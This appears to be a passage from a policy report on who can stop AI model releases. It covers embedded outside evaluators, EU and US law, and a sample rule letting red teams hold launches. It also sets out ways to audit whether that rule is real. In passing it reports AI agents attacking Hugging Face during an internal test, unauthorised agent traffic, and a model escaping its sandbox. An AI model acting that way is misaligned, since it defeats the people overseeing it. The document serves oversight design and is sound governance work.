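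OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models researchers use.

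The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's point about standards is fair because the practice is new, but it does not explain why Anthropic gave METR so much more access a month earlier. Evaluators have also begun to write standards. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside assessments.

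A study with limited access can still be worth doing. If OpenAI's alignment tests miss deception, Transluce may discover that without reading employees' Slack messages, and the discovery would affect every release that relies on those tests. Only an investigation of how the company makes decisions needs wider access, because the evidence is in conversations between employees.

### No evaluator can delay a release

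Neither company's published terms give an outside evaluator the power to delay a release. METR can publish a warning about an Anthropic model, but Anthropic can still release the model the same day. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom supervisors station inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner's employer can order the bank to correct a problem, while no organization with that authority backs METR. Some reformers have proposed a supervisor that would have it.

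Transluce comes closest to having a say, because its report goes to a committee that can stop a release. The committee doesn't have to act on the report or explain its decision to Transluce, but the report does bypass the executives whose tests Transluce is criticising. Because the committee gets so much of its information from OpenAI, an independent report might be more useful to it than another briefing from management.

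These assessments are too slow to be a good fit for a single launch. Apollo's project lasts four months. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, so a company could plan and drop a model before Apollo finishes its report. The assessments are better suited to finding faults in training and testing that affect several models.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September would also give developers time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. Security researchers follow a similar custom so that criminals don't learn about a flaw before it is fixed. But if a model hasn't been released yet, customers could be using it before they hear of the flaw. It would be fairer to delay the release and the report together.

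The principles invite assessors to check whether teams followed the conditions of their safety cases. Transluce and OpenAI also plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions. This would let an outsider see whether OpenAI's executives listen to their testers, which the current agreements don't allow.

### What governments can do now

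The European Commission has the clearest legal power over a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the *Code of Practice* helps companies follow. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can ask the developer to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk. Where necessary, it can tell the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

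A developer that disobeys an order from the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The Commission can also accept binding commitments from the developer instead of issuing an order.

The Act gives outside experts a formal way to start this process. A scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. The panel's position resembles that of the American safety boards.

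Developers must notify the Commission about their most capable models, but they don't need approval before releasing them. The Commission could act quickly against a model that customers are already using through the company's servers, but it could do much less about a model whose weights have been published.

In the United States, pre-release testing by the federal government is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, access to major models before and after release. Government testers have expertise that companies lack in some areas, especially where the relevant knowledge is secret, so a developer may take their advice, but it can also release the model before they finish testing.

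The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessment of its safety controls. If those agreements are enough to meet the commitment, a company can meet it without giving any assessor the power to delay a release.

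State laws focus more on disclosure than on stopping a launch. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state at each release how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply even if it reports that the evaluators did very little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office to oversee large developers and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

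An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to setting a condition for release. It would have required annual audits by outsiders and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

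States can also sue after an incident. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has yet to test that claim. A lawsuit can't undo a release or an incident, but the prospect of one means a chief executive has to consider more of the harm a release could cause.

SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state license independent private standards bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Such a body could hire specialists faster than a government agency and update its standards more often. But if developers can choose who certifies them, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient. A developer that failed certification would lose its legal protection but could still release the model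 unless the law made certification compulsory.

### The argument for a government gate

A government gate would require developers to get official approval before releasing certain models, as the FDA does for drugs. The best argument for it is that much of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company, so an executive may launch despite accurate warnings, as in the earlier calculation.

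A common rule would also help developers that want to be careful but fear falling behind rivals. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause partly for this reason. If all its competitors had to pass the same test, a delay would put it at less of a disadvantage. This only works within the government's jurisdiction, since foreign developers may be able to sell elsewhere or publish weights that anyone can download.

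A government can also compel access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and set most of the terms, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can decline to renew the agreement. An official agency could insist on interviewing employees, reading internal messages and testing the final version of a model. Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, which he prefers to stopping development. Under such a framework, a company should not be the final judge of its own safety case.

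### The argument against it

Power over releases could be more dangerous if a government held it than if a company did. Officials might approve a political ally's model and delay a critic's, or demand changes to how a model discusses the government. If approval were required only for public releases, the developer and any agency it worked with could keep using a powerful system that nobody else was allowed to have. Court review and published reasons for decisions would reduce these dangers, although a court case could take longer than the useful life of a model.

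Companies could also capture the agency that regulates them, though this would happen more slowly. An AI agency would have to recruit many of its experts from those companies, and they might later want to return. Large developers could also support complicated rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees shows that an agency can have all the legal power it needs and still know too little about what it approves. But without an agency, the evaluator may be one the company has picked, so the risk of capture is a better argument for funding the agency properly than for having none.

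The losses from delay depend on how long reviews take. Suppose an agency reviews 50 models a year, five of them seriously flawed, using tests as accurate as the red team's in the earlier example. On average, it stops 3.5 flawed models and nine sound ones. If a flaw does harm of 100 and each stopped launch causes a loss of 10, the agency prevents harm of 350 and causes losses of 125. The review also delays all 50 models. If that causes a loss of 2 per model, total losses rise to 225 and the review is still worthwhile. If it causes a loss of 5 per model, the total is 375 and the country would be better off without the review.

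These invented figures assume that companies would otherwise release every model. If developers already stop most flawed models themselves, the agency prevents less harm for the same delay. The calculation therefore favours a gate for a few dangerous or irreversible releases, such as published weights, where *H* is large, over one for every update. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 still applies, because somebody has to decide which models are dangerous enough to need a review before the agency has reviewed them.

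The most serious objection to letting an agency block releases is probably that current tests are weak. An agency that had to approve or reject models based on them would often approve unsafe models and reject safe ones, and companies would cite its approval in court when something went wrong.

That objection is much weaker against a government power to require a test. The UK's institute did not need to know how to certify GPT-5.5 as safe to say that it had not checked the final safeguards. A law could give an agency a fixed number of days with the release version and require the developer to wait for its report, as the Pentagon waits for the report of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and the agency could build a record of which of its warnings came true before anyone considered giving it a veto.

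## Writing the rule for holding a launch

A developer can write its own rule giving testers some power over launches, without waiting for a law. It should settle several awkward questions before a release date is near: which decisions the rule covers, what finding triggers a hold, who may call one, how long it lasts, who may override it and who hears an appeal. Lawmakers have mostly left these questions open. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

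### Which decisions the rule covers

A rule that covers only public releases is the simplest and does not restrict researchers. But it takes effect when a delay is most expensive, and it would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would start much earlier. She imagines a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Technical staff would have to present a safety case before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and whenever the model gained access to new systems, data or computing power. At each point, a board would have to approve the next step by a supermajority.

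Pausing a training run is technically simple and disappoints no customers. Before a run starts, though, the red team has no model to attack. It can test the sandbox, the monitoring and smaller models, so the trigger for a hold at this stage has to refer to those. The rule should also cover internal use, because the model may be working with employees' code and passwords. Internal use is easier to judge because the model exists by then.

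Limiting access to selected customers is often a compromise between a launch and a hold, so a rule that treats it as strictly as a public release removes a useful option. The compromise works only if the company can tell which users are eligible. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

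Publishing weights needs the strictest treatment, since nobody can undo it. The rule should probably not cover customers' own decisions, because a red team knows the model but not the customer's organisation. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that developers should be able to block dangerous releases, but would leave decisions about particular actions, such as whether an AI agent may change a bank's live systems, to the organisation accountable for them.

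### What finding triggers a hold

Most findings should not stop a launch. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) propose that companies refuse to release a model that crosses a threshold of intolerable risk. People outside the industry would help set the thresholds, with a margin for error. They also describe a useful intermediate step. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and it sped up work on safeguards in case a later version reached the critical level. A company can likewise set a low bar for telling the gatekeeper about a flaw and a higher one for stopping the launch.

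Severity is a poor trigger by itself, because a tester can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any flaw. The rule also needs a test of how solid the finding is. Take the limit from the earlier example, under which a release fails if more than two of 100 standard attempts get past the safeguard. If the attempts are independent, luck has a large effect on the result:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that one set of 100 breaks the limit | Chance that two sets both break it |
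|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 32% | 10% |
| 5% | 88% | 78% |

Suppose the company can accept a rate of 1 per cent but not 5 per cent. Waiting for a second tester to repeat the result before calling a hold would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the company would miss the worse safeguard 22 per cent of the time instead of 12. It's better to call a temporary hold after the first set of tests and use the time to run more. The first tester must still write down the method clearly enough for someone else to repeat it.

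Some alarming events happen only once, such as a model leaving its sandbox in a way nobody can reproduce. A rule that counts only reproducible results would exclude them. Holding the launch for a day or so gives engineers time to look for the cause without letting one odd result block the release for weeks.

### Who may call a hold

California faced a similar choice after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Under the rule it adopted, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Perez explains that refineries leave shutdowns to trained operators because an abrupt stop can itself cause an explosion or a toxic gas leak. Postponing an AI release seldom causes comparable harm, so this is a weak reason to make testers ask someone else to hold a launch.

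A better reason is that a gatekeeper has no personal stake in the finding. Hastings-Woodhouse also worries about sabotage by people who claim to be acting for safety. She would still let junior technical staff halt a training run immediately by going through one senior colleague on duty. They might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. Her alternative is to let staff request a pause that compliance officers must review quickly, but she doubts this would be fast enough if a model were escaping human control.

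When a release is four days away, there is time for a phone call, so the case for letting any one tester stop it is weaker than it is for a training run. The head of the red team could call a short hold, and the gatekeeper could decide whether to extend it. In the earlier calculation, the testers needed only enough power to make the chief executive wait for a second test. A tester whose boss dismisses a finding should be able to take it directly to the gatekeeper.

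### How long a hold lasts

Every hold needs a deadline, which should be based on how long a second test takes, and longer holds should need more senior approval. US law similarly limits some government orders to stop an activity. According to Perez, the Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order without going to court, but the order lasts for at most 60 days.

The rule must also cover what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the hold lapses, the product team can secure a launch by giving the second testers access too late, but if it continues, the testers can block the launch by delaying their report. One solution is to pause the deadline whenever the testers are waiting for something from the product team, and otherwise let the hold lapse for any release the company can withdraw. The hold should continue for weights, which can't be withdrawn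 once released.

Everyone also needs to know what would end a hold early. One developer promised to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it had contained a dangerous capability. Stelling and colleagues criticised it for not explaining what would count as sufficient. Anthropic set a better example in 2026, when it restored service after a government order. The government had justified the order by pointing to a way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method and restored access in stages, reaching users worldwide on 1 July. A red team should also try methods the engineers have not seen.

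### Who may override, and where an appeal goes

A rule for overriding a red team's hold should keep one accountable decision-maker without letting a chief executive who bears little of the harm decide everything alone. A company can let her decide about releases it can withdraw and require the board's agreement to publish model weights.

She should write down her reasons before the launch, when she does not know how it will turn out. One page is enough for the finding, the evidence, her reasons and the events that would make her withdraw the model. The testers should get a copy so they can correct errors about their work, and so should the board, because it can replace her. Outsiders should at least learn that an override took place. The details of the bypass can wait until engineers have fixed it.

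An appeal is useful only if it goes to someone who has not already decided the matter, which rules out someone in the position of the NASA administrator who overruled the two dissenters on STS-121. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, considers technical objections. The employee can then appeal the panel's decision. The product team also needs a way to appeal, because a mistaken hold can do damage. The launch has to wait while either appeal is decided, so a short deadline is important.

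### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes three industry-wide measures. The first is a named owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would add the outcome later. The record would also cover earlier choices that make a release hard to avoid, such as which evaluations staff ran and which incidents they classed as minor. The public would get a summary, while the evidence and the objectors' names would stay confidential.

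The second measure is a supervisor, a team of outsiders working inside the company with the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox

The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. All participating laboratories would contribute to a fund that paid the team, so no company could punish the team by cutting its pay. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The independent body could also extend a short emergency stop.

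Finally, each company would publish two durations for every new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to expose what they call review debt, which grows when a company starts on a new model before it has dealt with serious questions about the last one. The company would therefore commit in advance to what it must finish before the next step. They don't claim that a model is safe when checking takes less time than building. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

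For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish these records, powers and times. The supervisor's power to stop would need a contract and eventually a law. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore bring the stops into force only after a set number of laboratories had signed.

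They do not claim to have proved that any of this works. Their paper lists 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, as illustrations rather than evidence, and they acknowledge that the supervisor would depend on the company for access and expertise. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the record they recommend. A single developer can adopt that record next week at little expense but cannot create a supervisor with pooled funding, so its own gatekeeper will have to do the job with less independence.

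### Protecting the person who calls the hold

Rosenbacke and colleagues want anyone who objects to have the protection of the andon cord, a rope above Toyota's assembly lines that, they write, any worker can pull to stop the whole factory. Toyota describes a more limited effect. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a pull lights a numbered lamp and brings a supervisor to help. The line keeps moving until the end of the current job and stops there only if the problem remains unsolved. Lean Blog (2026), citing a handbook on Toyota's methods, puts this interval at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds and reports that most problems never stop the line. Toyota's online guide *Andon* states that every worker may stop production, but the company agreed with a reader that a pull first alerts the team leader.

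The cord is a better model for a temporary hold than for a veto. A worker can pull it without being certain. Somebody more senior must then come and look, and the line stops unless they fix the problem in time.

Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, points out that pulling the cord still has a downside for the worker, who is identified with the interruption, while a defect that nobody reports turns up later and isn't traced to anyone. In his view, the cord works because supervisors arrive without irritation and treat a false alarm as a good catch. According to the Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety*, Toyota expects workers to pull it as part of the job, and other organisations can't get the same benefits by copying one piece of the system. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, but they fit a red team, which may call only two holds a year and attract attention each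 time.

Workers on offshore oil and gas platforms have similar protection by law. BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, added stop-work authority to its rules in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators must give everyone "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work that poses an imminent danger, meaning work that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Work can resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that there is no such danger, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

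An AI developer can copy several parts of this rule. The word "reasonably" protects someone who calls a stop and turns out to be wrong. The rule also makes stopping a duty, so a worker doesn't have to choose to be difficult. But people don't always carry out such a duty. Perez cites an aviation study that found pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them.

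A ban on reprisals is hard to enforce against a manager who quietly passes over a tester for promotion a year later. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that objections come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, lets employees stay anonymous by sending a representative. In a red team of six, colleagues would probably guess who had objected, so making testers' pay and promotion independent of the launch protects them more reliably than anonymity.

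### A sample rule

The following rule would suit the developer in the example. It assumes that the board has a safety committee and that the gatekeeper works for neither the red team nor the product team. The numbers are illustrative.

1. This rule covers large training runs, first internal use, access for selected customers, public release and publication of weights.
2. Any tester may report a flaw to the head of the red team or directly to the gatekeeper.
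3. The head of the red team must call a hold if a flaw could seriously harm people outside the company and more than two of 100 standard attempts succeed, using a written method that others can repeat. Before a training run, a failed test of the sandbox or monitoring is enough. An equally serious event that nobody can yet repeat justifies a hold of one working day.
4. Other holds last five working days. The clock stops while the product team owes the testers access.
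5. During the hold, a second team tests the version that the company plans to launch, with all its safeguards.
6. By the deadline, the gatekeeper must lift the hold, allow a limited launch, or extend the hold until engineers meet written conditions. If the gatekeeper does nothing, the hold ends, except for publication of weights.
7. Only the chief executive may override a hold. She must first sign a page with the finding, her reasons and the events that would make her withdraw the model. Publishing weights also requires the safety committee's consent.
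8. The testers, the gatekeeper and the safety committee receive the page the same day. The company discloses the override when it launches the model.
9. The head of the red team and the product team may each appeal to the safety committee, which must uphold, change or reverse the decision within one working day. The launch waits for its answer.
10. Nobody may penalise an employee for an honest report or hold, even a mistaken one.

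### The example with the hold upheld

On Monday, four days before the release, a tester gets past the safeguard in five of 100 attempts and writes down the method. The head of the red team calls a one-week hold at 4 p.m. On Tuesday the product team objects that the red team tested the model without a filter that checks its answers. The objection is fair, so the second team receives the full release version that afternoon.

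The second team reports on Thursday. Four of 100 attempts get through both the safeguard and the filter, and a reworded version of the attack succeeds seven times. The gatekeeper extends the hold until both methods stop working and a further 300 attempts, using methods the engineers have not seen, all fail. If such attempts succeeded 1 per cent of the time, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of all 300 failing. The company announces that the release will be late.

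By Wednesday of the second week, the engineers have blocked both methods, but one of the 300 new attempts succeeds. The engineers make another change. The testers prepare a fresh set of attacks, and on the third Monday all 300 fail. The gatekeeper lifts the hold, and the company releases the model on Tuesday, 11 days late.

### The example with an override

Now suppose criminals are using a flaw in the company's existing model to take over customers' accounts, and the new model fixes it. Everything happens as before until Thursday afternoon, when the gatekeeper extends the hold. The chief executive decides that waiting would leave customers exposed too long. In a signed page, she gives both test results, explains why the engineers can't fix the old model sooner, and orders a stricter filter setting, which will also refuse some harmless requests. She promises to withdraw the new model if monitoring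 finds three accounts using the bypass.

The head of the red team receives the page and appeals that evening. He accepts that the account thefts are urgent but argues that they don't justify giving the new model to everyone. The safety committee hears both of them on Friday, so the company misses its announced date. The committee changes the override to allow a release only to existing business customers, whose accounts the criminals are attacking.

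Those customers get the new model on Monday, three days late. The company discloses that its chief executive overrode a safety hold and that the board narrowed her decision, but it does not describe the bypass. Everyone else waits until the engineers have met the gatekeeper's conditions.

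## Checking whether the power to stop is real

A company could adopt the sample rule word for word and still release every model on the date its chief executive first chose. The product team might hand over the release version the evening before the deadline, or the gatekeeper might lift each hold without reading the second report. To tell whether a company takes holds seriously, an outsider needs the records of particular launches, especially their dates, as well as the rule.

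### How advice comes too late

Suppose a plan allows four weeks for testing and the engineers deliver the model three weeks late. If the launch date stays the same, the testers have one week, although nobody decided that a week was enough. An inspector would compare the testing time in the original plan with the time the testers got.

Some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks before the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The testers finished in a single week despite complaints from employees, and one of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

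A representative of the team that ran the tests replied that a week had been enough to complete them, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem, and in April he agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. GPT-4o also received testing beyond that week, and OpenAI says that more than 70 outside experts helped to assess its risks.

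The party is weak evidence, because companies plan events early and can cancel them. The team's warning to the Safety Advisory Group matters more. Before there were any results, the team told the group that the group would have limited time to analyse them, which would make it hard to ask for another experiment. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company with something else to launch loses less by stopping the new model. But the plan would have helped only with flaws that the earlier version did not share.

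The red team's findings can also arrive after the real decision to launch, which may come well before the formal sign-off meeting. By then the company may have announced a date, promised the model to a large customer or paid for advertising. An inspector should identify the first commitment that would have been hard to back out of and check whether the red team had reported by that day.

When advice gets no written reply, leaders can agree with it in conversation and then not act on it. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. An inspector checking this account would have only two people's memories to compare.

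### How a veto stops applying

A company can weaken a veto by writing a trigger condition that no model will ever meet. An inspector can test for this by counting how many of the company's last ten serious incidents would have required a hold under the rule. If none would have, the trigger is too narrow or the incidents happened in settings the rule doesn't cover, such as internal use.

Companies can also change thresholds as their models approach them. In 2024 OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" for risk until safeguards had brought the score back to "Medium". Its 2025 framework calls for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, which leaves more to judgement. A company may have good reasons for such a change, since companies learn from their early tests and some old limits deserve to go. An inspector would want to know which test results the company had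 when it changed the wording. Microsoft's February 2026 framework ends with a change log, which at least makes such changes easier to find.

Softened severity ratings are harder to spot. A manager may persuade a tester to call a bypass "moderate" instead of "severe", and the launch goes ahead without an override. The manager is sometimes right, so to judge the change the inspector needs the first and final ratings, the name of the person who made the change, and any evidence that arrived in between. A rating lowered two days before launch without new evidence needs an explanation.

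Repeating a test until it passes has the same effect. Under the sample rule, a safeguard fails if more than two of 100 attempts get past it. A safeguard that lets through 5 per cent of attempts will pass a single set of 100 about 12 per cent of the time. If the engineers may run five sets and report the best, it will pass 47 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). An inspector should therefore ask for the results of every run. Results bunched just inside the limit are another warning sign. Across many safeguards, results of two and three successful attempts should be about equally common, and a log with nine twos and one three would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

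Testers may also never see the version that customers get, as happened with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5. Engineers can easily check this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, for the tested and released models. If the hashes differ, somebody changed the model after the test. The safeguards around the model need the same comparison.

### A test in India without approval

Sometimes a company doesn't ask the people whose approval it needs. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Kokotajlo told Roose that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. By Kokotajlo's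 account, the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small Bing trial had included some results from an early GPT-4. Microsoft said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. Late approval can't protect anyone who used the system before it was granted.

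While Microsoft's denial stood, the claim seemed weakly supported. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and noted the denial. It also suggested that agreements with OpenAI prevented former employees from saying more. Kokotajlo had risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign one that barred criticism of the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would release former employees from these agreements.

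In 2023, Microsoft described the board as a review process it had used on "several frontier models, including GPT-4". The description was accurate, since the board had reviewed GPT-4 before its public release, but a list of completed reviews leaves out any launch that skipped one. An inspector would do better to start with server records showing where a model has answered real users, then check whether each of those uses was approved beforehand.

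Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, reportedly made such a check in late 2022. Sam Altman had allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to a New Yorker reporter quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

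Responsibility for the India test is less clear. Madhyamam, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against running the test. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam misdates Microsoft's admission, so its other details may also be wrong. Courthouse News reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the test showed OpenAI failing to uphold its safety processes. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft is mostly to blame for starting it, and the main criticism of OpenAI is that its directors heard so little.

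### Three dismissed researchers

Testers will not use a power if they expect to be fired for using it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

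In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

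Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter also says that she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that board members and senior executives knew of the group's outside contacts.

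OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denied that it fires people for raising concerns. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations but declined to discuss details of individual cases. METR would not comment.

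Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A company can fire a troublesome employee for a real breach that it would have forgiven in someone else. To find out, an inspector would need the policy as it stood at the time, the date the investigation began, and records of how OpenAI treated similar breaches in other departments. The company has a fair reason to keep these private, but someone outside its management could examine them in confidence. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which could arrange this.

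OpenAI signed a narrow agreement with METR in November, so one of Korbak's fears has not come true. Balesni recalls that outside assessors were already negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. According to thezvi, he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had publicly promised much more.

The dismissals could make other testers more cautious even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them. An inspector could check for this by comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how often they contacted outside evaluators, in the months before and after the dismissals.

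### What an outsider could request

None of the following records requires a company to reveal how it builds its models:

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days between the testers' report and the decision | Whether anyone had time to act on the findings | The report may have lain unread |
| Share of decisions that changed after a challenge | Whether objections have any effect | Testers may raise only the objections they expect to win |
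| Overrides, with the written reasons | Who accepted the risk, and why | Managers can avoid an override by downgrading the finding first |
| Downgraded findings, with both ratings | Whether pressure softened the ratings | New evidence justifies some downgrades |
| Rehearsals of a stop, with the time each took | Whether the stop works and people know their part | People may behave differently when money is at stake |

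Requesting all of these together is better, because a company can look good on one and bad on another. A record of no overrides, for example, is reassuring only if there were also few downgrades.

An inspector will have few cases to examine. A company that changes half of its decisions after a challenge still has a 6 per cent chance of changing none of the next four (0.5⁴). With only four cases, an inspector learns more from reading the files than from calculating a percentage. For each serious finding, the file should contain the report, the reply, the decision and any changes the engineers made.

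A rehearsal tests whether people would carry out a stop. On an ordinary day, the gatekeeper could announce that the next release is on hold and record how long it takes for engineers to block it, the sales team to tell customers and the chief executive to find out. OpenAI's 35-second stop is a technical version of this, but it stops a running model. Cancelling a launch also involves people who have made promises to customers, and some of them may not know whose instruction to follow.

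Written files matter more in a company that reorganises often. The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, so the person who led the group during an old launch may have moved on. People may even dispute whether a team still exists. After reports in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the team's research leaders report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). TNW also reports that one stated aim of merging OpenAI's safety and research groups was a "more direct role" in launch decisions. Comparing the share of decisions that changed after a challenge before the merger with the share since would give some idea of whether it achieved that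 aim.

### Why a count of stops is ambiguous

It is hard to judge whether a red team can really stop a launch from how often it has done so. In the earlier calculation, the red team raised an alarm on a quarter of models. If the gatekeeper held all of those, the chance of ten launches in a row without a stop would be only 6 per cent (0.75¹⁰), so such a run would look suspicious. But engineers who know that the red team is strict may fix most flaws before testing. If alarms then fall to 5 per cent of models, the chance of ten launches without a stop is 60 per cent.

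Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's safety procedures "rarely seemed to slow anything down". That could be because nobody heeded the review board or because products seldom needed stopping. His complaint is persuasive mainly because he also named a launch that had skipped the review.

A high count of stops is no easier to interpret than a low one. It may result from skilled testers, careless engineers, or a gatekeeper who objects to everything. A company might also describe a commercial delay as a safety hold. Stops also differ in importance, yet delaying a minor feature for a day counts the same as cancelling a flagship model.

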